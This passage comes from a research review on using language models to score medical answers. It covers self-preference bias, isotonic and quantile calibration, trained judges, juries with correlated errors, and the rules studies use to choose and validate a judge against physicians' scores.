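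They also conclude that Qwen3-Next-80B is biased towards models from its own family, because it agreed best with the physician on their answers, but the counts don't support this. Compared with the physician, Qwen3-Next-80B was about 6 points more generous to the two Qwen models than to the other three. The gap was larger for the three judges that are not Qwen models, at about 12 points for GPT-5.1, 10 for Gemini and 8 or 9 for MedGemma. Something about the Qwen answers appealed to most judges, and it affected the Qwen judge least. With 100 answers per model and one physician, differences of a few points could also be chance. MedGemma-27B didn't favour the Gemma family either.

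### GPT-4o and the doctors in CLEVER

Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, compared GPT-4o with two medical models made by their own company, John Snow Labs. Doctors compared the answers blind on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. On summaries of clinical notes, for instance, they preferred the company's small model for factuality 47% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time. GPT-4o then ranked the answers of all three models, including its own.

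GPT-4o's rankings differed clearly from the doctors', and Kocaman and colleagues suspect that it recognised its own answers and favoured them. The evidence for this is weak. They also write that GPT-4o preferred the company's small model, which is hard to reconcile with self-preference. The doctors hardly agreed with one another. On factuality, the intraclass correlation for a single doctor was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the version, so a second panel of doctors might have differed from the first as much as GPT-4o did.

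Each doctor had fairly stable standards, but these differed from one doctor to another, so carelessness was not the main cause of their disagreement. When the doctors repeated their comparisons two weeks later, they kept about 83% of their original choices, and each doctor's intraclass correlation with their own earlier ratings was between 0.60 and 0.93.

### Two studies that found no self-preference

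Rouillard and colleagues looked for the same bias in their three judges on the South African hospital cases. Each judge scored 3,334 diagnoses, most written by language models, including models from the judges' own makers. The researchers used regression to estimate how much a judge's score rose when the diagnosis came from its own maker's model, after adjusting for the case and each judge's general strictness. On the 1-to-5 scale, the rise was 0.041 points for the main diagnosis (95% interval 0 to 0.082), 0.037 for safety, 0.024 for reasoning and 0.003 for the alternatives.

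Unlike the MedQADE comparison, this regression removes the effect of each judge's leniency. As described, however, it does not adjust for the quality of each diagnosing model. The diagnoses came from four makers, only three of which had a judge on the jury. Unusually good diagnoses from the fourth maker would raise the scores that judges gave to other makers' models and hide some self-preference, while poor ones would make self-preference appear where there was none. A large hidden bias is unlikely, though, because the judges ranked their own models about where the other judges ranked them.

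Buckley and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 on four of their five tasks and found "no systematic self-preference". They left out the emergency cases because the patients' records could not go to outside companies. The two judges of endovascular cases did not seem to favor their own answers either, since each gave its own answers fewer points than the other judge gave them.

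### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the judge did | What it could compare the answer with | Did it favour its own answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Chose between two answers | Nothing | Yes, most clearly GPT-5.5 |
| Kocaman and colleagues | Ranked three answers | Nothing | Suspected |
| Philipp and colleagues | Marked correct or incorrect | The flashcard's answer, as a guide only | Four of five models, leniency not removed |
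| Belmadani and colleagues | Marked equivalent or not | Reference answer | No, once other judges are compared |
| Rouillard and colleagues | Scored from 1 to 5 | The physician panel's diagnosis and reasoning | No |
| Buckley and colleagues | Scored against a rubric | Detailed rubrics | No |

The pattern fits the idea that a reference answer or a detailed rubric protects against self-preference by letting the judge see where an answer differs from it. Otherwise the judge has to check the answer against its own knowledge, which is also what produced the answer when the judge is scoring itself. MedQADE is consistent with this, because its judges were told that the flashcard's answer was for orientation and not for marking.

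But the two studies without a reference also asked for choices or rankings, and choosing can magnify a small bias. The specialists called Gemini's and Claude's answers about equally accurate in 45% of comparisons. If a judge has to avoid ties and very slightly favours its own answers, it could choose them in nearly all of those comparisons instead of half. The same bias would add a few hundredths of a point to their average score on a scale of 1 to 5. The small shifts in the South African study therefore don't rule out a visible self-preference when the same models choose between answers. The order of the two answers also affects choices, as the German audit showed, but Feng and colleagues randomised it, so it adds noise without favouring any system.

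The studies also differ in how much their judges reasoned. Feng and colleagues and Philipp and colleagues set their judges to minimal or near-minimal reasoning, while Rouillard and colleagues used reasoning models at their default settings. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test on exam questions, reasoning effort hardly changed judges' verdicts, but those judges were given the correct solution.

No study varied one of these conditions while holding the others fixed. Such a study would need several models that each write answers and then judge every answer, singly and in pairs, with and without a reference. It would also need the double subtraction above to remove leniency. Feng and colleagues have released their questions, answers and ratings, so the main thing still needed is a set of reference answers for the 620 questions.

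## Experiments that correct a judge's scores

If a judge scores answers a point too low, an evaluator can keep it and correct its scores by calibrating them on a sample of answers scored by physicians. Researchers have also trained judges on physicians' scores and combined several judges into a jury. Calibration changes only the scale of the scores, while training and combining judges can also change how answers are ranked.

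### Isotonic regression on the eight answers

Isotonic regression is a conversion method with one assumption, that a higher score from the judge never means a worse answer. It has three steps:

1. Group the answers by the judge's score and average the physician's scores in each group.
2. Go through the averages in order of the judge's score. If an average is lower than the one before it, merge the two groups and average all their answers together.
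3. Repeat until the averages never fall, then replace each of the judge's scores with the average of its group.

The table applies these steps to the invented judges A, B and C from the first section.

| Judge | Judge's score | Physician's scores for those answers | Average | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| A | 2 | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
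| B | 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2, 5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1, 3, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1, 5 | 3 | 3 |

The score groups for judges A and B need no merging. For judge C, the answers it scored 3 average 2.75, lower than the 3.5 for the answers it scored 2. Merging these two groups gives six answers with an average of 3.0. The last group also averages 3.0, so all of judge C's scores become 3.

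Conversion cuts judge A's typical error (the root mean squared error) from 0.87 to 0.29 and judge B's from 1.32 to 0.50. Judge C's falls only from 1.73 to 1.50, the same error as giving every answer the physician's average score. The AUCs for A, B and C remain 1.0, 0.90 and 0.50. Isotonic regression corrects A's strictness and B's leniency and compressed score range, but C's scores still don't separate good answers from bad ones.

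All three judges now average exactly 3.0, like the physician. This always happens because merging groups keeps the sample's average unchanged (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025, *Causal Judge Evaluation*). Removing a judge's leniency on the sample used to fit the calibration is therefore no evidence that the judge is good. The spread of the converted scores is more informative, because the worse a judge discriminates, the more its converted scores shrink towards the average. Their standard deviation is 1.47 for A, 1.41 for B and 0 for C, against 1.5 for the physician's scores.

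### Matching the spread instead

Some methods aim to reproduce the physicians' spread. Quantile matching replaces each of a judge's scores with the physicians' score at the same percentile. For judge C, this turns 2 into 1, 3 into 4 and 4 into 5. The converted scores have the same standard deviation as the physician's, 1.5. But judge C now gives a 5 to an answer that the physician scored 1 and a 1 to an answer that the physician scored 5, and its typical error rises to 2.35.

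*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared these and many other conversion methods on five datasets from outside medicine, with human scores from 1 to 5. In the typical test, isotonic regression reduced the average error by 26% and quantile matching by 31%. Quantile matching also brought the distribution of scores 28% closer to the human one, while isotonic regression moved it 9% further away. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.49 before and after conversion. Quantile matching is therefore a good choice for a judge that already ranks answers well, but it is misleading for one that ranks them poorly, because it makes the scores look more like human scores without improving the ranking.

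Fitting the methods on all the available human scores, rather than a tenth of them, reduced error by only 4.3%. The kind of task mattered more than the number of human scores. No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, a dataset in which each question has its own criteria, and Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate conversion for each quality or rubric. HealthBench would pose the same difficulty, because whether Gemma or GPT-4.1 gave higher scores there depended on the type of criterion.

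A conversion can improve the ranking if it uses more than the judge's score. Landesberg and Narayan first predict the human score from the judge's score and the answer's length, then apply isotonic regression to that prediction, so two answers with the same judge score can get different converted scores. Adding length improved the ranking in their experiments because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. Including length could help with judges like Claude and Gemini in the Rwandan study, which rewarded length much more than the clinicians did.

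### Calibrating the South African jury

Rouillard and colleagues calibrated their three strict judges with isotonic regression, fitting a separate conversion for each judge and each of the four qualities, or 12 in all. They used the 330 diagnoses that the first panels had scored, which came from 23 language models and the treating doctors. To test the conversions on diagnoses not used to fit them, they used five-fold cross-validation, fitting on four fifths of the sample and testing on the remaining fifth until each part had served as the test. The conversions barely differed between rounds.

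The table gives results for the jury's score, the mean of the three judges' scores. The third column, calculated from the published error and shift, shows what adding a constant to every score would achieve.

| Quality | Typical error, raw | Typical error, constant added | Typical error, calibrated | Spearman, raw and calibrated | Weighted kappa, raw and calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis | 1.37 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.68, 0.67 | 0.44, 0.54 |
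| Alternative diagnoses | 1.72 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.22, 0.39 |
| Reasoning | 1.51 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.66, 0.63 | 0.40, 0.50 |
| Patient safety | 1.67 | 1.39 | 1.33 | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.33, 0.36 |

Calibration reduced the error on every quality, but adding a constant to the jury's scores would have achieved nearly all of the reduction, because the jury's main error was being about a point too strict.

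The remaining errors are large because the jury orders the diagnoses only moderately well. If the rank correlation is treated as an ordinary correlation, a value of 0.67 means that converting the jury's scores can reduce the typical error by about 26% compared with giving every diagnosis the average score. For patient safety, where the correlation is 0.51, the reduction is only about 14%, so a calibrated safety score for a single diagnosis is not much better than the average score.

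Weighted kappa improved for the jury but fell by 0.06 to 0.08 for o3 alone on the main diagnosis, reasoning and safety. o3 was the least strict judge, so it had the least to gain from removing the shift. Isotonic regression also narrowed o3's scores, and weighted kappa is lower when the spread of scores differs from the physicians'.

After calibration, the jury's scores were closer to the first panels' scores than the second panels' were. In repeated random samples from the 30 diagnoses that all of them had scored, the jury had the smaller typical error 95% to 100% of the time, depending on the quality being scored, compared with 57% to 94% before calibration. The comparison favours the jury, since its scores were converted to the first panels' scale and the second panels' were not. The second panels were also strict by 0.1 to 0.67 points.

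The researchers then fitted the conversions on all 330 diagnoses and applied them to about 3,000 others, mostly from ten newer models. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* reports that the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 29% to 13%, and attributes this to calibration raising scores that cannot exceed 5. Shrinkage towards the average probably contributes too. In the extreme case of judge C, every answer gets a 3, so any two systems would appear equally good. A small gap between calibrated averages is therefore weak evidence that two systems are equally good.

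Calibration hardly affected the ranking of the models. Rouillard and colleagues report that Kendall's tau with the panels' ranking of eight sources of diagnoses rose from 0.78 to 0.82. But the minimum they report for the individual judges fell from 0.86 to 0.79, so it is unclear whether the ranking improved.

### PrecepTron, a judge trained on a few cases per task

Training a judge changes how it assesses an answer, so it can correct the order of the scores as well as their level. Buckley and colleagues built PrecepTron by training Qwen3-32B on part of the GRAND-ROUNDS scores. Qwen3-32B is an open model that had agreed with physicians less often than the best proprietary judges. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights. Each rubric has its own set, so the two tasks on the Bond scale share one.

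The training data came from 2 to 46 cases per task, and the test used different cases. The table gives agreement with physicians, using the same tolerances as for the untrained judges, with weighted kappa in brackets.

| Task | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM case conferences | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 92% (0.68) |
| Landmark cases | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
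| Grey Matters cases | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 95% (0.90) |
| NEJM Healer | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 77% (0.83) |
| Emergency cases | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 88% (0.66) |

Agreement rose by 4 to 15 points and matched or exceeded the physicians' on three of the five tasks. The largest gain, on the Landmark cases, came from 93 scored answers to only two cases. On the emergency cases, agreement rose but weighted kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60, so the training may have made those scores worse.

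Buckley and colleagues did not compare training the judge with simply converting its original scores. Part of PrecepTron's gain may come from matching the physicians' leniency, which isotonic regression on the same 93 answers might also have achieved. Rank correlations before and after training would show how much of the gain came from better discrimination.

### Keeping the judge from repeating the commonest score

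Physicians in these studies gave mostly high scores, so a model trained on these scores can do well by predicting a high score every time. Buckley and colleagues counteracted this by dividing the training answers into low, middle and high scores. They repeated answers in the smaller groups until each group matched the largest or reached five times its original size.

To test balancing, they trained the judge with and without it, three times each with different random seeds. On NEJM Healer, average weighted kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 without balancing, because the scores collapsed towards the most common values. Simple agreement only fell from 79% to 77%, so it would not have revealed the problem. On the other four tasks, the unbalanced judge did about as well, and its agreement was 2 to 4 points higher on three of them. The table's kappa of 0.80 for NEJM Healer comes from a single run,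 and the three-run average is 0.72, so PrecepTron is probably further from the physicians' 0.83 on this task than the table suggests.

Changing only the prompt did not work consistently. Buckley and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3-32B five answers with physicians' scores as examples, which helped on some tasks but reduced agreement on NEJM Healer from 76% to 67%. They also used GEPA, a program that writes and tests new prompts, with up to 15 versions per run. It reduced agreement on the Grey Matters cases from 72% to 63%. Both tests used only this open model, and examples did help the GPT-4o judge described in the Mayo Clinic review.

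### Whose standard the trained judge learns

A judge trained on one panel's scores learns that panel's preferences, including its leniency. In one case from the NEJM conferences, the correct diagnosis was a hole between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. Given only the first 20 tokens of the case, roughly a sentence, GPT-5 suggested an overactive thyroid and two rhythm disorders. PrecepTron gave this list 5 out of 5, the score for a list that includes the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call the score a borderline judgment and suggest that the physicians who supplied the training scores may have been lenient.

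This also limits what PrecepTron's other results can show. Buckley and colleagues used it to rescore the answers from five published studies and reached the same main findings as the original physicians. If those physicians were too generous to a model, a judge trained on their scores would be too generous in the same way. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that matching a study's findings reproduces its standard and does not independently check its clinical judgments.

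Buckley and colleagues reply that the preferences can be "swapped out". Researchers could train one version of the judge on generalists' scores and another on specialists', or use a small sample from local physicians to adapt a national benchmark. That would make the choice of standard explicit and show how much a conclusion depends on it. They have not yet tried this, and it would not settle which panel is right. In Basu's study of health-record questions, the lenient physician passed twice as many answers as the strict one, so judges trained on one or the other could report accuracies that differ by a factor of two.

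A trained judge also has an advantage when its agreement with physicians is compared with the agreement between physicians, because it was trained on the panel's scores and a second physician has not seen them. The judge trained on physicians' verdicts in *ClinConsensus* has the same advantage.

### Averaging several judges

A jury's score is usually the average of its members' scores. Averaging judges A, B and C from the eight-answer example gives a mean of 3.08, close to the physician's 3.0, because A's strictness and B's leniency nearly cancel out. The AUC is 1.0, the same as judge A's. But the standard deviation falls to 0.64, lower than that of any of the three judges, so the jury's scores need calibration even more than the individual judges' scores.

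A jury can also be worse than its best member when its members differ in strictness. Buckley and colleagues averaged the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5. On the Landmark cases, the average agreed with physicians on 44% of answers, while Gemini alone agreed on 68%. The other two judges were much stricter than Gemini there, which put the jury's scores about 2 points below the physicians' on average, just outside the 1.9-point tolerance. On the NEJM conferences, the jury agreed with physicians on 83% of answers and GPT-5 alone on 87%.

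Calibrating each judge before averaging should prevent this. Rouillard and colleagues did so and found that averaging first and calibrating afterwards worked about as well. Their judges were all strict by similar amounts, so the order may matter more for a jury like Buckley's.

### MedHELM's jury and the removal of leniency

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) use a jury of three LLMs to score free-text answers in MedHELM, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each rate an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score is the mean of the nine ratings. All three are among the nine models that MedHELM ranks, so each gives a third of the ratings for its own answers.

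To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers, at least two per answer. Bedi and colleagues standardised each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation, then calculated intraclass correlations (ICC). Standardising removes differences in leniency and spread, so the ICC measures only whether raters prefer the same answers. The ICC can't show whether MedHELM's scores, such as the 0.74 to 0.85 out of 1 that most models get for writing clinical notes, are too high or too low.

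The table also includes ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning.

| Answers | Jury with clinicians | BERTScore with clinicians | ROUGE-L with clinicians | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 31 notes on patient visits | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 25 answers to health questions | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

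Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury agrees with clinicians better than clinicians agree with one another and better than the automatic measures. The evidence is weak. The 95% interval for the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, which includes all the other figures in its row. On the visit notes, the jury did worse than word overlap. The ICC is also the version for an average of two raters, so 0.47 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.3. The paper does not compare the jury with its individual members, so it is unclear whether using three judges helped.

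### Dropping the highest and lowest scores

*ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used five judges to score simulated conversations in which a model questions a patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. For each of seven qualities, it dropped the highest and lowest of the five scores and averaged the other three. This trimmed mean prevents one erratic judge from distorting the score. None of the judges was among the 15 models tested, although four of the five came from companies whose models were tested.

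Three experts, two physicians and a doctoral student with clinical training, also scored the conversations. Their scores correlated with the jury's at 0.80 to 0.87, among the highest correlations in the medical studies. However, correlation does not measure leniency, and Tang and colleagues did not test whether a plain average or a single judge would have done as well.

Trimming can also discard the only accurate score. If five judges score a dangerous answer 1, 4, 4, 4 and 5 for safety, the plain average is 3.6. The trimmed mean drops the 1 and the 5 and gives 4.0. For safety, an evaluator might do better to send any answer with even one very low score to a physician.

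### Why the South African jurors missed the same dangers

Averaging reduces errors only if the judges make different ones. Rouillard and colleagues found that their jury rated 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses much safer than the panel did. That rate is lower than those of Opus and Gemini but higher than o3's 3.2%, so using o3 alone would have produced fewer of these errors.

The three judges' 15 individual errors involved only eight diagnoses. A majority was wrong on five of the eight, and the counts imply that all three judges were wrong on two of those five. If the judges had erred independently, two or more of them would have been wrong on the same diagnosis less than once on average. Averaging the three judges' scores gave a severe error on four of the eight diagnoses.

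Some of the overlap may come from the test itself. The judges all lacked the same information, such as the age of the stroke patient, and in another case the panel had overlooked a diagnosis that the model gave. Adding more judges would not correct either problem.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this overlap with a formula for the number of independent votes that a jury is worth:

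effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people per question. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. The same calculation for the severe errors in South Africa gives a correlation of about 0.6, so the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 votes, though eight diagnoses are too few for a precise figure.

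Kohli's jury was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the judges by their accuracy or using a statistical model of their errors recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the jury lost through overlapping errors. Asking one model several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a correlation of at least 0.94 between the errors in a Qwen3 judge's repeated votes. In the same paper, juries of models from different families also fell short of what independent judges would achieve.

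Evidence from medical criteria is similar. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries of three and four judges on several datasets, including HealthBench, and took the median of each jury's scores. No jury was significantly better than the best single judge on any dataset.

These comparisons assume that the evaluator knows which judge is best, and finding that out requires physicians' scores. Kohli notes that an earlier study by Verga and colleagues (2024) found juries superior because it compared them with the average judge instead of the best one. A jury therefore protects an evaluator who has no physicians' scores from picking the worst judge by accident. On the South African diagnoses, the jury's rank correlation with the panels on the main diagnosis was also slightly higher than that of its individual members, at 0.68 compared with 0.64 to 0.65.

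## How published studies choose and validate their judge

Finding the best judge requires physicians' scores, and most published medical studies collect few of them. Practice ranges from PsychiatryBench, which chose the judge that seemed most discerning without checking it against psychiatrists, to MAM-AI, which chose its judge by comparing candidates against thousands of physicians' verdicts. A few benchmarks from 2026 also publish a rule for accepting a judge.

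### What two scoping reviews counted

In a scoping review, which maps the studies on a subject without pooling their results, Li, Li and colleagues searched five databases for papers from January 2023 to February 2026 whose title or abstract contains a phrase such as "LLM-as-a-judge" or "GPT as judge". They screened 541 records and kept 134 studies. For another scoping review, Li, Akhtar and colleagues searched six databases from January 2020 to January 2026 with much broader terms. A keyword filter removed 11,006 of the 12,379 records before anyone read a title. The final 49 studies include 16 that the team found outside the databases. Neither review covers every relevant study, because the first search misses any study that calls its judge a grader, and the keyword filter in the second may have removed relevant papers.

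OpenAI's models are the most common judges in both reviews. Of the 49 studies, 36 used a GPT model, and 27 of those used no other family. Llama models were used in 8 studies, Claude in 6 and Gemini in 4. The popularity of GPT models does not show that any particular one is a good judge, because they judge very differently. In the studies described earlier, GPT-5.1 rejected many answers that physicians accepted, while GPT-4o mini approved nearly all the faulty reasoning it was given.

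Li, Akhtar and colleagues also counted the people who took part in checking each system.

| Human evaluators | Studies, of 49 |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 1 to 4 | 21 |
| 5 to 19 | 10 |
| 20 or more | 5 |

At most 36 studies compared their judge with people, because the count includes studies whose experts only prepared reference outputs. Bias tests were rarer. Three studies tested whether the order of the answers mattered, two tested self-preference and one tested the effect of length. None tested whether the judge's scores stayed the same over time.

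Li, Li and colleagues conclude that judges often agree moderately to strongly with experts, but this covers only the studies that checked. The agreement ranges in the other review also need care because they mix different measures. For complex reasoning tasks, the range is 0.47 to 0.71. The lower end matches the intraclass correlation of MedHELM's jury and the upper end matches HealthBench's macro-F1, which are not on a common scale.

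To fill the gaps, Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a framework for deciding what evidence a medical judge needs before people rely on it. It groups the requirements under validity, safety and accountability, and sorts uses into three tiers by clinical risk. Their main concern is that a judge and the model it scores may have the same gaps in knowledge and so make the same errors. They argue that standard agreement measures cannot detect this, but agreement with physicians can. If physicians mark the same answers and notice such an error, it shows up as a bad answer that the judge passed. MedJUDGE is a conceptual proposal, and only one of the 49 studies in their review had a judge in routine use.

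### A selection rule written before the comparison

Hisada and colleagues fixed their rule for choosing a judge before they compared any candidates for JHealthBench-L, the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. Two physicians marked one model's answer to each of 77 consultations, criterion by criterion, and a group that included physicians settled the disagreements. This produced 997 final labels, 48% of them "met". The rule has six parts:

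1. Rank the candidates by macro-F1 against the final labels.
2. Use the macro-F1 between the two physicians, 0.756, as a reference line.
3. Treat a candidate as equal to the best one if the 95% interval for the difference between them stays above −0.03.
4. Among the equals, prefer a model that runs on the laboratory's own computers, then the cheapest.
5. Exclude a candidate if more than 1% of its replies are unusable, or if three repeated gradings agree on fewer than 90% of criteria.
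6. If the judge and an answering model come from the same developer, also report that model's rank under a second judge.

They tested nine configurations of five models. The table shows each model's best configuration. The last column is the average difference between an answer's score from the judge and its score from the final labels, on a scale where 1 is full marks.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Average shift in score |
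|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default reasoning | 0.847 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | −0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −0.22 |

Qwen3.8-27B became the main judge. Gemini 3.8 Flash with low reasoning effort, which scored 0.846, became the second judge because it was the cheapest of the commercial models that performed equally well.

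All nine judge configurations beat the physician threshold of 0.756, so it excluded none of them. The threshold was easy to beat because it measures agreement between two individual physicians, whereas the judges were compared with labels that a group had settled. Against those labels, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any judge. That comparison favours the physicians because their own verdicts went into the labels, so the best judges are probably somewhere between worse and slightly better than a single physician.

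The rule also does not account for strictness. All nine candidates were stricter than the final labels, and the two chosen judges differ by about 0.1 in the average score they give the same answers. This difference hardly affected the study's main measurement, how much scores change when physicians adapt the translated criteria to Japanese practice. On nine models the change was 0.035 with one judge and 0.036 with the other. But the two judges could give different results on whether a system scores above 0.5.

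The sixth part of the rule mattered because Qwen3.8-27B is both the main judge and one of the 18 models it ranks. The physicians had marked only answers by Claude, Gemini and GPT models, so their labels cannot be used to check whether the judge scores Qwen's answers too leniently. The second judge, which agreed with the main judge on 86% of verdicts, gives some protection against this.

### Comparing a judge with individual physicians

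Zhao and colleagues considered only one judge, gpt-oss-120b, for their evidence-traceable benchmark. They required its macro-F1 against the majority vote of three physicians either to reach the lower quartile of the physicians' own macro-F1 scores or to have a 95% interval that included the physicians' average. Each physician was in turn compared with the other two, so the physicians and the judge were scored against references of similar quality, which makes this standard fairer than the threshold in JHealthBench-L.

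The judge reached 0.930 (95% interval 0.915 to 0.945). The three physicians reached 0.883, 0.913 and 0.918. Their lower quartile was therefore about 0.90, so the judge met the first condition.

The second condition is weaker, because a small sample makes it easier to meet. With few answers, the interval is wide and likely to include the physicians' average even if the judge is worse than they are. This happens with the benchmark's safety criteria, which give a score of zero to any answer with a critical error, such as changing a laboratory value. On these criteria, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.906, below the physicians' lower quartile (0.911) and average (0.930). Its interval ran from 0.825 to 0.970, which includes the physicians' average, so the judge would still meet the condition.

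The following counts are calculated from the published figures for these criteria. Among 297 verdicts, the physicians' majority found 17 critical errors. The judge caught 14, missed 3 and raised 3 false alarms, so its recall was 82%, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 96%. When the judge misses a critical error, the answer keeps its points instead of scoring zero. The judge's 98% accuracy on the same criteria makes it look much more reliable than its recall does.

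The check also covered only 159 answers, all from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and all about laboratory reports. The team did not check the judge on written clinical scenarios, which supply 49% of the benchmark's points. gpt-oss-120b had also helped to audit the criteria while physicians were writing them. The same medical error by that model could therefore have affected both the criteria and the scores, although the physicians reviewed its findings, which limits this risk.

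### Each judge version as a separate rater

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tests AI agents that search the medical literature and answer questions about treatments. The reference for each of the 65 questions is a recent Cochrane review, a systematic summary of the relevant trials. A judge marks each answer against about 10 criteria, some of which subtract points.

Gumus treats each version of a judge as a separate rater, as different from the next version as one physician is from another. The program therefore stores the judge model, its settings, and the versions of the prompt, scoring code and rubric with every score. Physicians will later mark four agents' answers to 13 questions, 52 answers in total. Gumus chose the questions so that their average scores spread evenly over the range, and fixed the set with digital fingerprints before any physician saw it. The physicians will not know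 which model wrote an answer or how the judges marked it. The main judge will be whichever of two judges has the higher macro-F1 against the physicians.

No physician has graded an answer yet, so the benchmark's scores depend on the first judge alone. A second judge agreed with it on 94% of 8,047 decisions in the main condition. But on a smaller set of 169 answers, the second judge penalized 43% for citing an irrelevant source, while the first penalized 1% and a third penalized 5%. With the first judge, no two agents in the main condition differed enough to rank. With the second judge, three pairs did, but none did when this penalty was left out.

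At a rate of 43%, the second judge would apply the penalty to about 22 of the 52 answers in the planned sample, enough for physicians to tell whether it is right to do so. Gumus expects kappa to be uncertain by 0.10 to 0.14 in either direction with a single physician, so the sample is less suited to detecting small differences.

### Instructions tuned on physicians' scores

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, used one judge, gpt-oss-120b, and tuned its instructions. In their benchmark, models give a second opinion on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Six physicians scored opinions from 0 to 3 on criteria such as factual grounding, management and safety. For each criterion, a program wrote 25 variants of a short additional instruction, compared the judge's scores under each variant with the physicians', and kept the variant with the smallest average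 error. The team reserved 80 cases for this search and 30 for validation.

On the validation cases, the average error fell from 0.86 points without additional instructions to 0.78 with the selected ones. Compared with the better of two starting instructions, the error fell from 1.22 to 0.63 for factual grounding and from 0.89 to 0.50 for management, but it rose from 1.00 to 1.07 for safety and stayed at 1.67 for the quality of the final conclusion. On this last criterion, the judge did worse than giving every opinion a score of 1.5, which could never produce an error above 1.5. The published errors include a penalty for replies without a usable score, which may account for part of the 1.67.

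These figures seem to come from far fewer than 30 cases. Physicians and the judge both give whole-number scores, so an average error over nine scores must be a multiple of 1/9, and an average over three such runs a multiple of 1/27. All the published validation errors are consistent with three cases, which would give nine scores for criteria that apply to three parts of an opinion and six for criteria that apply to two. The training errors are consistent with nine cases in the same way. If this is right, the tuning may have found instructions that suit a few cases, and the gains could disappear on others. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that the physician-scored sample was limited.

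Their judge, gpt-oss-120b, also scored its own answers. It ranked second of eight models on the final reports, 0.03 to 0.04 points ahead of the third. The team notes the possible self-preference, but without a second judge, as in JHealthBench-L, readers cannot tell whether the model deserved second place.

### What nine question–answer pairs can establish

A benchmark of questions about HIV care checked its judge on nine question–answer pairs. Suppose the judge matched the clinicians on all nine. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the agreement rate p at which nine matches in a row would still occur 2.5% of the time:

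p⁹ = 0.025, so p = 0.66

A judge that matches clinicians on nine out of nine answers could still disagree with them on a third of all answers. A single mismatch would make the confidence interval for the agreement rate much wider.

| Matches out of 9 | 95% interval for the true agreement |
|---|---|
| 9 | 66% to 100% |
| 8 | 52% to nearly 100% |
| 7 | 40% to 97% |

Correlations from small samples are also imprecise. With nine pairs, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.96, which ranges from nearly useless to excellent.

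The number of bad answers matters even more than the total number of answers. If two of the nine answers are bad and the judge catches both, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 16% to 100%. The judge would have to catch all of about 35 bad answers to raise the lower bound to 90%. Nine pairs are enough to find a broken prompt or a judge that misreads the scale, but not to distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one.

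### Screening judges without physicians

Some teams have no expert scores at all when they have to pick a judge. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, describe a way to narrow the field first. They trained small models to coach dental hygiene students, on scenarios that Claude Sonnet 5 had written. Five judges, three running locally and two commercial, scored the answers on seven qualities. The screening has four steps after the team has defined what to measure:

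1. Look for missing, duplicated or constant scores, and for scores outside the scale.
2. Check whether each local judge agrees with the commercial judges about as well as they agree with each other.
3. Check whether a judge favours models from its own family or from the family that wrote the training data, compared with a control judge.
4. Check whether the choice between the coaching models changes with the judge or with the handling of damaged answers.

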